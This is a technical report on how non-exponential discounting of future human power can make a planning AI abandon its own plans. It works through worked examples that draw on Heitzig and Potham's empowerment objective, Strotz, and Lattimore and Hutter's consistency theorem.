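# Time inconsistency in AI plans that weigh future human power non-exponentially

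## Human power as something an AI plans over

A plan is time-inconsistent if the agent that made it later recalculates the best course of action and rejects it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists have known about the problem since the 1950s, mostly from people who plan to save but then spend. It can also arise in an AI system whose objective adds up some quantity over future dates, since each date must be given a weight. If the weights depend on distance from the present and do not shrink by the same factor with each further period, the system's ranking of two plans can reverse merely because time has passed.

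An AI might add up human power in this way, meaning people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This objective is meant to help people without the AI having to guess what they want. Other approaches depend on that guess. In an assistance game, for example, the AI starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it through interaction. Guessing is hard because people's goals change and the same behaviour often fits several goals. An AI that keeps many goals within reach can let people choose among them. Some researchers also hope that this objective would counter gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control as automated systems take over more decisions.

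Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective of this kind largely from axioms. Their AI, which they call the robot, plans with a world model that lists the possible states, the actions open to the robot and to each human in each state, and the probability of each next state given those actions. The model also predicts how a person would act in pursuit of a given goal, but does not estimate which goal the person actually has. The robot computes its objective from this model and receives no external reward. To keep the mathematics simple, Heitzig and Potham assume that the world has finitely many states, never returns to an earlier one and eventually stops.

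### One person's power

The construction starts with one person and one goal, where a goal is a condition that the world either meets or does not. The person's capability C for that goal is 1 if the condition already holds, and 0 if the world has stopped without meeting it. In every other state, C is the average capability over the possible next states, multiplied by a factor γ_h slightly below 1. C is therefore a probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With γ_h = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has capability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

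Individual power I then combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

If a person can attain any of four goals with certainty, and we ignore the discount for delay, each capability is 1, the sum is 4, and the person has 2 bits of power. Each additional bit means the person can attain twice as many goals with certainty.

The exponent ζ has to be larger than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. If the same person had an even chance of attaining whichever of the four goals they pursued, the sum would be 4 × ¼ = 1 and their power would be 0 bits. If each of the four outcomes had probability ¼ whatever the person did, their power would be −2 bits, compared with 2 bits under full control. This symmetry is one reason for choosing ζ = 2.

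The model of human behaviour accounts for error. Someone who often picks the wrong option has lower capabilities, so adding options beyond a certain number reduces their power. Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of options for a person with reliability parameter β_h is roughly (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six when β_h = 2 and ζ = 2.

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, measures how much a person's actions influence future states and ignores the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how this can go wrong with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three time steps. The AI can either let the person move towards the goals or free up a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any of them. Empowerment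 is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with assistance, even though the person with the switches can attain none of the goals. The capability-based measure is higher with assistance, at 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

### From a population to one score per period

The next step combines everyone's power in a given state into present aggregate power P:

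P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 1 bit and the other 3, P drops to about 0.68, though the total is still 4 bits. If both start with 1 bit, no gain for one can make up for the other falling to none. P also falls when a group grows from one person with 2 bits to two such people, which looks odd for a measure of total power. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading P as a measure of disempowerment with the sign reversed.

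The robot adds up a transformed version of P over time, −2^(−ηP). Heitzig and Potham describe this quantity as an intrinsic reward for the robot; this report calls it the power score of the period. It is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. For one person, with ξ and η both equal to 1, the power score is minus one divided by the number of goals the person can attain with certainty. Four goals give −0.25, two goals give −0.5 and eight goals give −0.125. Halving the number of goals from four lowers the score by 0.25, while doubling it raises the score by only 0.125, so the objective favours steady power over power that swings from period to period. A larger η strengthens that preference.

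To assess long-term power at date t, the robot weights the power score of each date u by γ_r^(u−t), where γ_r lies between 0 and 1, then adds up the results and averages over the possible futures. The general formula has another parameter, ρ, which penalises uncertainty about how the future will go. The objective reduces to this expected sum only at ρ = 1, so we take ρ = 1 from here on. The value of a state is then its own power score plus γ_r times the expected value of the next state. This recursion makes planning manageable because the robot can start from the final states and work backwards, choosing the best action in each state based on the values of the states that come after it.

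The factors γ_h and γ_r are easy to confuse. γ_h is part of the power score and discounts a goal according to how long a person needs to attain it. γ_r applies to power scores after they are computed and sets how much next year's human power counts relative to this year's. The time inconsistency discussed here comes from the second kind of weighting.

Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to those that lead to more long-term human power. A parameter β_r sets how strongly it favors them. Heitzig and Potham do this out of caution, because the world model may be wrong and the metric may miss something important about power. As β_r grows, the robot approaches always taking the best action, which is the simplest case for comparing plans.

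*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the objective. It models human behaviour somewhat differently, but its per-period reward has the same form as the later power score, and it sums the rewards with the same kind of weights. The paper also reports a test in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. With γ_r = 0.99, a weight that takes about 69 steps to fall by half, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without any information about which cell the person wanted to reach. This is weak evidence about large environments with real people, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests there.

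### Weight functions

The factor γ_r^(u−t) is one example of a weight function, which sets how much a power score counts at each distance from the present. The table compares it with three others.

| Weight function | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.9^t | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
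| Fixed window of five further periods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hyperbolic weights fall fast at first and slowly later. Present-biased weights, also known as quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta weights, are 1 for the present and β times δ^t for every later distance t. They drop sharply once, just after the present, and decline exponentially from then on. The economist David Laibson introduced them, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes them as a mathematically tractable approximation to hyperbolic discounting. A fixed window gives full weight to everything within a set distance and none to anything beyond it.

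The choice of weights can determine what the AI does. Suppose a person relies on an AI-run service that lets them attain any of four goals with certainty. The AI can take the service down for one period to upgrade it. The person can then attain only two goals during the upgrade, but eight in each of the three periods afterwards. The upgrade lowers the person's power score by 0.25 now and raises it by 0.125 in each of the three later periods, so the AI upgrades if the weights of those periods add up to more than 2. Exponential weights with a factor of 0.9 add up to 2.44 and the fixed window's weights to 3, so the AI upgrades in both cases. Hyperbolic weights add up to only 1.08 and present-biased weights to 1.22, so in those cases the AI leaves the service as it is.

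An AI that counts the near future heavily may be a poor steward of people's long-term power, but it can still stick to its plans. Consistency depends on how the weights of two dates compare. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that under exponential weights, the relative weight of two dates a fixed number of periods apart is the same however far off they are. In the table's first row, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. In the hyperbolic row, that ratio is 0.5 between distances 0 and 1, and about 0.92 between distances 10 and 11.

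All published human-power objectives that weight future dates appear to do so exponentially. In the 2026 paper, an axiom about how power adds up over time forces the exponential form. An appendix sketches a variant in which each person's future power has its own discount factor, perhaps reflecting life expectancy, but the weights for each person are still exponential. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) score one state at a time and put no weights across dates. They use a finite window, but only to limit how long a person has to attain a goal. They add that a deployed objective would have to aggregate over the states that the AI's policy visits.

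An AI that weighs human power hyperbolically, or with a present bias, is therefore hypothetical so far. Heitzig and Potham supply the power score and the exponential sum. Claims about what happens under other weights, including the upgrade example above, are derived by replacing γ_r^(u−t) with a different weight function and applying the general theory of time-inconsistent choice.

### Replanning

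A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state the AI might be in, or to each combination of state and date where necessary. When the AI plans, it picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected power scores as seen from that moment. Replanning means making this choice again at a later date, with all distances counted from the new date. The distances change even if the world model, the power scores and the probabilities stay the same.

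Suppose the AI, planning at date 0, can sacrifice human power at date 10 for a gain at date 11. Under the hyperbolic weights in the table, date 11 counts about 0.92 times as much as date 10. When the AI replans at date 10, the two dates are at distances 0 and 1, and date 11 counts only half as much as date 10. Under present-biased weights, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Under exponential weights, it stays at 0.9. Among weights that depend on distance alone, only exponential ones keep the ratio constant for every pair of dates.

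A designer could attach weights to fixed calendar dates rather than to how far away they are. The year 2040 would then keep its weight as it drew nearer, and replanning would not change how 2040 compares with 2041. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses the term "time homogeneity" for the assumption that weights depend only on distance in time, and treats it as separate from the property that lets a planner break a long delay into shorter steps.

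The economist Robert Strotz analysed the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56). *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* summarises his central result as showing that a plan that is optimal today may no longer look optimal tomorrow, even without new information. The three standard responses go back to his paper. A naive planner follows whatever plan is best today and wrongly assumes it will keep to it. A planner that precommits acts now to force itself to follow today's plan later, or to give itself an incentive to do so. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts what it will choose later and picks the best action available now given those choices. Strotz called this last response consistent planning. Mathematicians now usually call such a plan an equilibrium policy, and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*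 (2026) studies when such policies exist in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

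## When re-evaluation reverses a plan

Suppose an AI that plans for human power controls a fuel reserve it can use only once. If it uses the fuel at date 10 (option A), 16 people in a remote area can each attain four goals in that period instead of two. If it waits until date 12 (option B), the fuel does the same for 24 people. With ξ and η both 1, going from two goals to four adds 0.25 per person to the power score, so A adds 4 units at date 10 and B adds 6 units at date 12. The AI has until date 10 to decide and learns nothing new in the meantime.

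The table shows each option's weighted value as the AI recalculates it at successive dates, first with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) and then with exponential weights that are multiplied by 0.9 each period.

| Date of evaluation | A, hyperbolic | B, hyperbolic | A, exponential | B, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2.36 | 2.87 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
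| 8 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 3.24 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.86 |

With hyperbolic weights, A is worth 4/11 at date 0 and B is worth 6/13, so the AI plans to wait. The two options tie at date 7, and A is worth more from date 8 onwards. At date 10 A is worth twice as much as B, so if the AI recalculates at that date, it uses the fuel at once, and the 24 people it had planned to serve get nothing. The fuel, the people and the probabilities are all as the AI expected at date 0.

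With exponential weights, B is worth 1.5 × 0.81, or about 1.2 times as much as A, at every date. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the ratio would be 0.96, and the AI would prefer A throughout and never plan B.

Whether the AI reverses its plan also depends on how large B's gain is relative to A's. Under the hyperbolic weights in the table, the AI plans B and then switches to A if B's gain is between about 1.2 and 3 times A's. Above that range it prefers B at every date, and below it, A. With k = 0.1 instead of 1, the weights fall more slowly and the range narrows to between 1.1 and 1.2 times. The AI would then keep to its plan in the fuel example, where the ratio is 1.5, even though its weights are still hyperbolic.

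### Why only exponential weights survive replanning

In his 1955 paper, Strotz asked when someone who keeps re-evaluating a plan will go on following it. In his basic case, a person has a fixed stock of something to consume between date 0 and date T, and there is no uncertainty. At date τ, the person looks for the consumption path with the highest value of

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it yields at that date, and λ is the weight function, which depends on the distance t − τ. In the case of human power, if the AI could spread its fuel over many dates, C would be the fuel it uses at each date and u the resulting power score.

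In the best plan, moving a little consumption from one date to another cannot raise total weighted utility. The weight of a date times the marginal utility of consumption at that date must therefore be the same for all dates. For a plan made at date 0, marginal utility must rise at the same proportional rate as λ(t) falls.

If the person replans at a later date τ, the condition has the same form, but marginal utility has to rise at the rate at which λ(t − τ) falls. If the old plan is still the best one, marginal utility follows the same path as before, so the weight function must fall at the same proportional rate at distance t as at distance t − τ. Since this has to hold for every later τ, the rate must be constant, which is true only of exponential weight functions, λ(t) = k^t. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and illustrated it with the years 1957 and 1958. Under such weights, their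 relative importance is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who divides consumption between them in 1956 would make the same division a year later.

Strotz then allowed u to depend on the plan in almost any way, including on what happens at later dates. His main condition was that neither u nor the constraints depend on the date of evaluation. This matters for human power because people's current capabilities depend on what the AI will do later. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot's policy influences its own reward.

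Because of this dependence, re-evaluation can reverse a plan even under exponential weights. Suppose the AI plans to provide a service at date 3. The prospect of the service adds 1 unit of power score at each of dates 0, 1 and 2, since people can already pursue goals that rely on it, but providing it lowers the power score by 2 units at date 3. With a factor of 0.9, the gains are worth 2.71 at date 0 and the loss 1.46, so the best plan includes the service. At date 3 the gains lie in the past and only the loss is left, so the best plan no longer includes the service. Strotz kept past dates in his sum to allow for effects of this kind, whereas the human-power objective adds up power scores only from the current date onwards. The reversal comes from leaving out past dates, not from the weights. In the fuel example the gains are fixed numbers, so only the weights can cause the reversal.

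### Distance from the present and the calendar

Strotz illustrated the difference between distance-based and calendar weights with the example of champagne on 26 September. He might value it more as the day approaches, in which case the weight changes with time, or he might value it because 26 September is his birthday, in which case the weight stays the same. He said economists often overlooked this distinction because it makes no difference in a theory that treats the present date as fixed.

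Calendar weights would prevent the reversal in the fuel example. If date 10 keeps a weight of 1/11 and date 12 a weight of 1/13, their hyperbolic weights at date 0, then A is worth 0.36 and B 0.46 whenever the AI recalculates, so it waits until date 12 as planned. The hyperbolic shape alone therefore does not cause the reversal. The original AI changes its plan because it measures each date's distance from the present whenever it recalculates, which raises the weight of date 10 to 1 when that date arrives.

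Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, developed a general test that covers both kinds of weights. They let an agent use a different list of weights at each date of evaluation. The lists are consistent if, in every possible environment, they agree on the best policy for the dates that remain. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13 establishes that this is the case exactly when each later list is a positive multiple of the first on the remaining dates:

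d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k

In this formula, d^k_t is the weight given to date t when evaluating at date k. The multiplier α_k can vary with the evaluation date k, but it must be the same for every date t on the list.

With a factor of 0.9, the exponential weights for the first four dates are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. One period later, the three remaining dates have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, each about 1.11 times its earlier value. The hyperbolic weights for the same four dates are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. One period later, the remaining dates have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which are 2, 1.5 and 1.33 times their earlier values, so the weights do not all rise in the same proportion.

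One half of the proof is short. If the AI multiplies all the remaining weights by the same positive number, the value of every policy changes by that factor and their ranking stays the same. For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, show that any list that is not a multiple of the first leads to a disagreement in some environment:

1. Suppose first that a remaining date has a positive weight on one list and a weight of zero on the other. Offer the agent a choice between a reward of 1 at that date and no reward at all. It strictly prefers the reward under one list and is indifferent under the other, so the lists disagree about which policies are best.
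2. If the zeros match, look at the dates with positive weights. There must be two of them, t₁ and a later date t₂, for which the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between the lists. If all such ratios were equal, a single multiplier would fit.
3. Pick a number r between the two ratios, and offer the agent a choice between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂.
4. The agent takes the earlier reward if r is above the ratio and the later one if r is below it. Since r is above the ratio on one list and below it on the other, the two lists lead to opposite choices.

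The fuel example has this structure. A's gain is 4/6, or 0.67, of B's. Under hyperbolic weights, the ratio of date 12's weight to date 10's is 11/13, or 0.85, when evaluated at date 0, and 0.33 when evaluated at date 10. The gain ratio of 0.67 lies between these two values.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If weights depend only on distance, the second list is the first list shifted by one date. It is a multiple of the first only if each weight is the same fraction of the weight before it, which makes the weights exponential.

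An agent that keeps its first list of weights satisfies the theorem, whatever the shape of that list. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of weights t^(−β), where t is the agent's age and β is greater than 1. These weights are not exponential, yet they are consistent, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. A fixed lifetime, with full weight up to a set date and none afterwards, is also consistent, unlike a window that moves with the present. Tying weights to calendar dates is therefore one possible remedy for an AI that would otherwise abandon its plans.

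### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

Two properties that resemble time consistency cause some confusion in this literature. Weights are time-invariant if, at every date, the agent applies the same rule based on how far away in time an outcome is. They are stationary if, on any given day, delaying two options by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) treats the three properties separately, and *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2006) finds that, for its weight functions, any two of them imply the third. Tyson calls time invariance "stationarity" and calls stationarity, as defined here, "log-linearity."

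Heitzig and Potham's exponential weights have all three properties. Their prefix independence axiom, a form of stationarity, requires that adding the same first period to two courses of events not change how they rank. The robot also applies the same formula at every date, so its weights are time-invariant. Together, these two properties keep its ranking of options with fixed gains consistent over time.

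Taken alone, stationarity is the least compelling of these properties. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it has no intuitive appeal, whereas time consistency has some, and that convincing preferences can violate stationarity while remaining time consistent. The fixed weights of 1/11 and 1/13 produce preferences of this kind.

The distinction affects what one can learn from questioning an agent on a single day. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Someone who gives both answers on the same day has non-stationary preferences. Whether they will change their mind in three years depends on whether they will still weigh rewards by delay in the same way. Likewise, an AI's answers to such a pair of questions would let a tester predict an abandoned plan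 only if the tester also knew that the AI measures delay from the current moment each time it re-evaluates.

### The direction of the shift

When weights do move with the present, their shape determines whether replanning favours earlier or later human power. Let option A yield a gain of a at distance t, and let option B yield a larger gain b a further g periods later. With weight function w, the AI prefers B if

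w(t + g) / w(t) > a / b

As the two dates approach, t shrinks on the left-hand side while the right-hand side stays fixed. If the ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier date's rises with distance, it falls as the dates come closer, so the later option becomes less attractive relative to the earlier one. If the ratio falls with distance, the later option becomes more attractive.

Under the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), the ratio is (1 + t)/(1 + t + g), which rises with distance. With a gap of two periods, it is 0.85 at distance 10, 0.67 at distance 3 and 0.33 at distance 0. An AI with these weights may therefore drop B for A as the dates approach, but it will never drop A for B unless something else changes. Present-biased weights can also cause a switch from B to A, but the ratio falls in a single step. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, B is still ahead at date 9, by 2.19 to 1.80. At date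 10, A leads by 4 to 2.43. Someone who had the AI recalculate every period would see it confirm the plan through date 9, then abandon it at date 10, when the fuel could be used immediately.

With a fixed window, the AI switches the other way, from acting early to waiting. The ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier date's is 1 when both dates are inside the window and 0 when only the earlier one is, so it falls as the dates get further away. If the window covers the current period and the next five, neither option counts before date 5. At dates 5 and 6 only A counts, so the AI plans to use the fuel at date 10. At date 7, date 12 enters the window, B outweighs A by 6 to 4, and the AI decides to wait. If there were always a better option just beyond the window, the AI could keep waiting forever.

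Strotz described both tendencies in people. He thought that most people overvalue the near future, like someone who resolves to save more but plans to start next month. Without training or insight, such a person becomes a spendthrift. In a footnote he added that someone whose weights rose with distance would become a miser, always saving for an expenditure that never comes. For the rule above to give this result, the weights have to grow by a smaller factor each period. If the factor stayed the same, the weights would be exponential and replanning would not change the plan.

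### Changes of plan caused by new information

An AI can also have good reason to change its plan. Suppose the AI with exponential weights has decided to wait for date 12, but at date 9 it learns that a road will close, so the fuel will reach only 16 people if the AI waits. B now adds 4 units instead of 6. At date 10 these are worth 3.24, against 4 for A, so the AI uses the fuel at once. The reversal comes from the new information rather than the weights, because the AI would have planned A from the start if it had known about the road.

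A policy can specify in advance how to respond to such news. Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency for such policies by comparing the action that the original best policy assigns to a given history with the action the agent chooses when it gets there. If an AI's policy was "wait, unless the road closes" and the road closes, the AI is still following its plan when it uses the fuel early.

If the world model left out the possibility of a closure, one can add the news to the model and recompute the best policy with the date-0 weights. If this policy also calls for A, the news explains the switch. If it still calls for B, the weights explain the switch.

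This test requires access to the AI's model and weights, and choices alone are much weaker evidence. Suppose B has one chance in ten of adding 60 units and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected gain is still 6. If the AI with exponential weights had to name an option at date 0, it would name B. If it learned by date 10 how B would turn out and could choose again, it would switch to A nine times out of ten. An observer would see frequent reversals even though the AI's weights are consistent.

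In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) examine studies in which people choose in advance and then choose again after receiving more information. They prove that, when preferences are single-peaked, such a study can rule out time consistency only if people's later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of their earlier one. Preferences are single-peaked when the options have a natural order and become less attractive the further they are from a person's favourite. In the fuel example, switching to A would prove time inconsistency only if it happened in all ten cases. If it happened in nine, B might be good enough in the tenth to justify the original choice. Strack and Taubinsky add that researchers can identify time inconsistency in settings where they can measure people's preferences in money.

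Chance can also produce a switch. Heitzig and Potham's robot randomises its choices, so it might use the fuel at date 10 even though waiting has the higher value. For such a robot, time inconsistency means that re-evaluation changes the probabilities of its actions. With hyperbolic weights, the policy it computes at date 0 makes waiting the more likely action at date 10, but when it recomputes the policy at date 10, waiting becomes the less likely one.

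## How non-exponential weights enter a human-power objective

An AI can abandon its plans even if its designer never chose a hyperbolic discount curve. This can happen when the designer limits how far the AI looks ahead, gives each person a separate discount factor, turns an uncertain risk into a fixed discount curve, or takes the weights from human choices. Only the separate discount factors come from a published human-power objective, the appendix variant by Heitzig and Potham. The other three cases are derived from the general theory.

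### A look-ahead window that moves with the present

Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation, so a designer may limit the AI to a fixed number of steps. Empowerment often has such a limit built in, since its n-step form considers only a person's next n actions.

Whether the limit causes inconsistency depends on where the designer puts it. If the AI computes an n-step measure for every future state and adds up the results with exponential weights, the limit is part of the power score, as γ_h is, and the weights across dates stay exponential. But the AI might instead judge a plan only by how much power it gives people now, counting a goal only if people can attain it within n steps. Each time the AI replans, it then counts goals it had previously ignored, as it did with the fixed window in the fuel example.

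Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the delay never ends. Their agent counts only the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At the first step, the agent plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second, it would rather wait and collect 3/4 at the third. It keeps planning to collect at the next step and never does. With exponential weights and a factor of 0.9, the agent would wait two steps and collect 3/4, because waiting a third step would lower the discounted value from 0.61 to 0.58.

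The reward could be the gain in human power from releasing a tool that improves a little with each period of development. An AI with a two-period window would keep improving the tool, so people would never get to use it. If the world eventually stops, as Heitzig and Potham assume, the AI would release the tool at the last possible moment.

This may rarely matter in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom behave this badly, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. They also prove that if the weights change only slightly from one date to the next, the resulting loss is small, as measured by the original weights. A designer who cuts off exponential weights far enough ahead therefore loses little. With a factor of 0.9, a cutoff after 50 periods drops only about 0.5% of the total weight, while a cutoff after five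 drops 59%.

### A separate discount factor for each person

Heitzig and Potham's main objective combines everyone's power within a period before discounting it. The appendix variant reverses the order. It first adds up each person's power over time with a personal factor γ_rh and then combines the totals. With ρ = 1, the formulas are:

L_h = −log₂ E[sum over dates u of γ_rh^(u−t) × 2^(−ηI_h)]

L′ = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξL_h))

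Here E is the average over possible futures, and L_h is one person's long-term power. If ξ is also 1, the exponent in the second formula undoes the logarithm in the first. The AI then simply wants the following sum to be as small as possible on average:

sum over people and dates of γ_rh^(u−t) × 2^(−ηI_h)

If everyone has equal power at each date, the terms for a given date differ only in their weights, so the weight of that date is proportional to the average of the personal weights. For two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the average at distance t is (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2.

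| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, 0.9^t | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Second person, 0.5^t | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Next period's average divided by this one | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The ratio in the last row starts at 0.70, the unweighted average of the two factors. At greater distances the second person's weight almost vanishes, so the ratio approaches the first person's factor of 0.9. Because the ratio rises with distance, replanning favours earlier gains, as it does under hyperbolic weights.

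This happens in the fuel example if half the people in each group have a factor of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The AI plans to wait until date 12, when it can help more people, and still prefers to wait when it replans at date 8. From date 9, it prefers to use the fuel at date 10. It would always wait if everyone had a factor of 0.9, and always use the fuel early if everyone had 0.5. Each weight function is consistent on its own, and the reversal comes from averaging them.

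An AI with personal discount factors can also switch whom it plans to help. Suppose that at date 3 it can either raise the first person from two attainable goals to four or the second person from one to two. With η = 1, the gains are 0.25 and 0.5. Discounted to date 0, they are worth 0.18 and 0.06, so the AI plans to help the first person. When it replans at date 3, both people have a weight of 1, so it helps the second person.

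Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. They consider a group that chooses one stream of consumption for all its members. Each member discounts the future exponentially and always prefers more consumption to less, but the members' discount factors differ. The group ranks the streams with a collective utility function, which has to meet two main requirements:

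- If everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking is time-consistent, which Jackson and Yariv define as not changing when the same first period is added to both streams, or when a period in which the streams agree changes in the same way in both.

An earlier version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* proves that a smooth collective utility function can be time-consistent and respect unanimous preferences only if it uses a single member's discount factor. If no two members share a factor, that member is in effect a dictator. The published version (2015) states that every non-dictatorial method that respects unanimous preferences is time-inconsistent. The conflict disappears if all members have the same factor or if there are only two periods.

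A compromise discount factor can make the AI reject a plan that is better for everyone. Suppose two people have factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the designer uses 0.7 for both. A plan raises both people's power scores by 0.047 now, lowers them by 0.14 in the next period and raises them by 0.10 in the period after that. The plan is worth about 0.002 to each person at their own factor, but about −0.002 at 0.7, so the AI rejects it. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv construct a case like this for any collective factor that differs from every member's own.

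How much this matters for human power depends on what the factors represent. In Jackson and Yariv's model, they are people's own preferences, so overruling a unanimous group looks wrong. In Heitzig and Potham's appendix, they describe how the robot weighs each person's future, and the robot can use them without asking anyone. A designer could therefore keep one factor for everyone, as in the main objective, and accept that the AI will sometimes reject a plan that would increase every person's L_h. Heitzig and Potham prefer their main version for other reasons, including that it gives a single score per period that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can use as a reward.

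Jackson and Yariv also show that the inconsistency is always a present bias if the members value consumption in the same way and the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. For example, if the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weights are exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weights from the fuel example. Majority voting can instead produce a cycle. Three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 can prefer a second plan to a first, a third plan to the second, and the first plan to the third, each time by two votes to one.

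Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object to the definition of time consistency behind this result. They argue that it combines stationarity with time invariance, because it assumes that the group applies the same ranking at every date. Without that assumption, a group can stick to its plans while still taking everyone's discount factor into account. The share of influence that person i has at date τ must then be

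w_i γ_i^τ / (sum over people j of w_j γ_j^τ)

where w_i is the person's share at date 0 and γ_i is their discount factor. For the two people with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, equal shares at date 0 become 99.7% and 0.3% by date 10, which hardly looks fair. The appendix formula instead gives both people a weight of 1 whenever the AI replans, and this resetting is what causes the reversals. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, likewise recommends representing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions rather than a single one.

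### Uncertainty about a constant risk

The same average can arise with only one person, or when everyone has the same factor. Suppose that in each period some event could permanently end human control. Suppose also that the AI cannot influence this risk, and that nothing it does after the event affects people's power. The difference between two plans at a future date then matters only if people are still in control at that date. Power scores after the event may be very low, but they are the same under both plans, so they cancel out of the comparison.

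If people have a known 0.9 chance of keeping control in each period, the chance that they still have it after t periods is 0.9^t. A constant known risk therefore produces exponential weights, and Lattimore and Hutter mention such a risk as one justification for them.

Suppose the AI does not know whether the chance per period is 0.9 or 0.5 and considers both equally likely. The chance that human control lasts t periods is then (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2, the same curve as for the two people. Jackson and Yariv note that the biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how uncertainty about a constant risk can generate hyperbolic discounting. They also cite the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who found that uncertainty about future rewards can look like a present bias.

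An AI with this curve has no reason to abandon its plan if it treats each period in which people keep control as evidence that the risk is low. After ten such periods, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.9 figure from 50% to 99.7%. The table applies this to the fuel example and compares an AI that updates its beliefs with one that returns to even odds each time it replans.

| Date of evaluation | Use at date 10, reset | Wait for date 12, reset | Use at date 10, updated | Wait for date 12, updated |
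|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 2.16 | 3.22 | 3.90 |
| 9 | 2.80 | 2.56 | 3.59 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.18 | 4.00 | 4.85 |

At every date, the AI that updates values waiting about 1.21 times as much as using the fuel early. By date 10, it has divided all the remaining weights by the same number, the chance at date 0 that human control would last until date 10. This keeps the weights in proportion, as Theorem 13 requires.

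Updating also prevents time inconsistency when the weights are hyperbolic. If the AI initially considers every survival chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, its weights are 1/(1 + t). After n periods of continued human control, they become 1/(1 + t/(n + 1)), which is still hyperbolic but much flatter. At date 10, date 12 has a weight of 0.85 instead of the 0.33 it would have without updating, so the AI still prefers to wait.

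The reset columns show what happens if a designer calculates the survival curve once, stores it as a weight function and has the AI apply it from the present each time it replans. The AI then ignores the evidence that human control has lasted this long. The columns also give the values for the two groups of people with separate discount factors, because the formula is the same.

Millner and Heal's shares shift by the same formula as the updated beliefs, with discount factors in place of survival chances, but the justification is different. The AI updates its beliefs because only one of the two survival chances can be right, and continued human control is evidence against the lower one. That reason doesn't apply to the shares, because the people with the lower discount factor are still there at date 10, and the passage of time alone gives the AI no reason to give them less weight.

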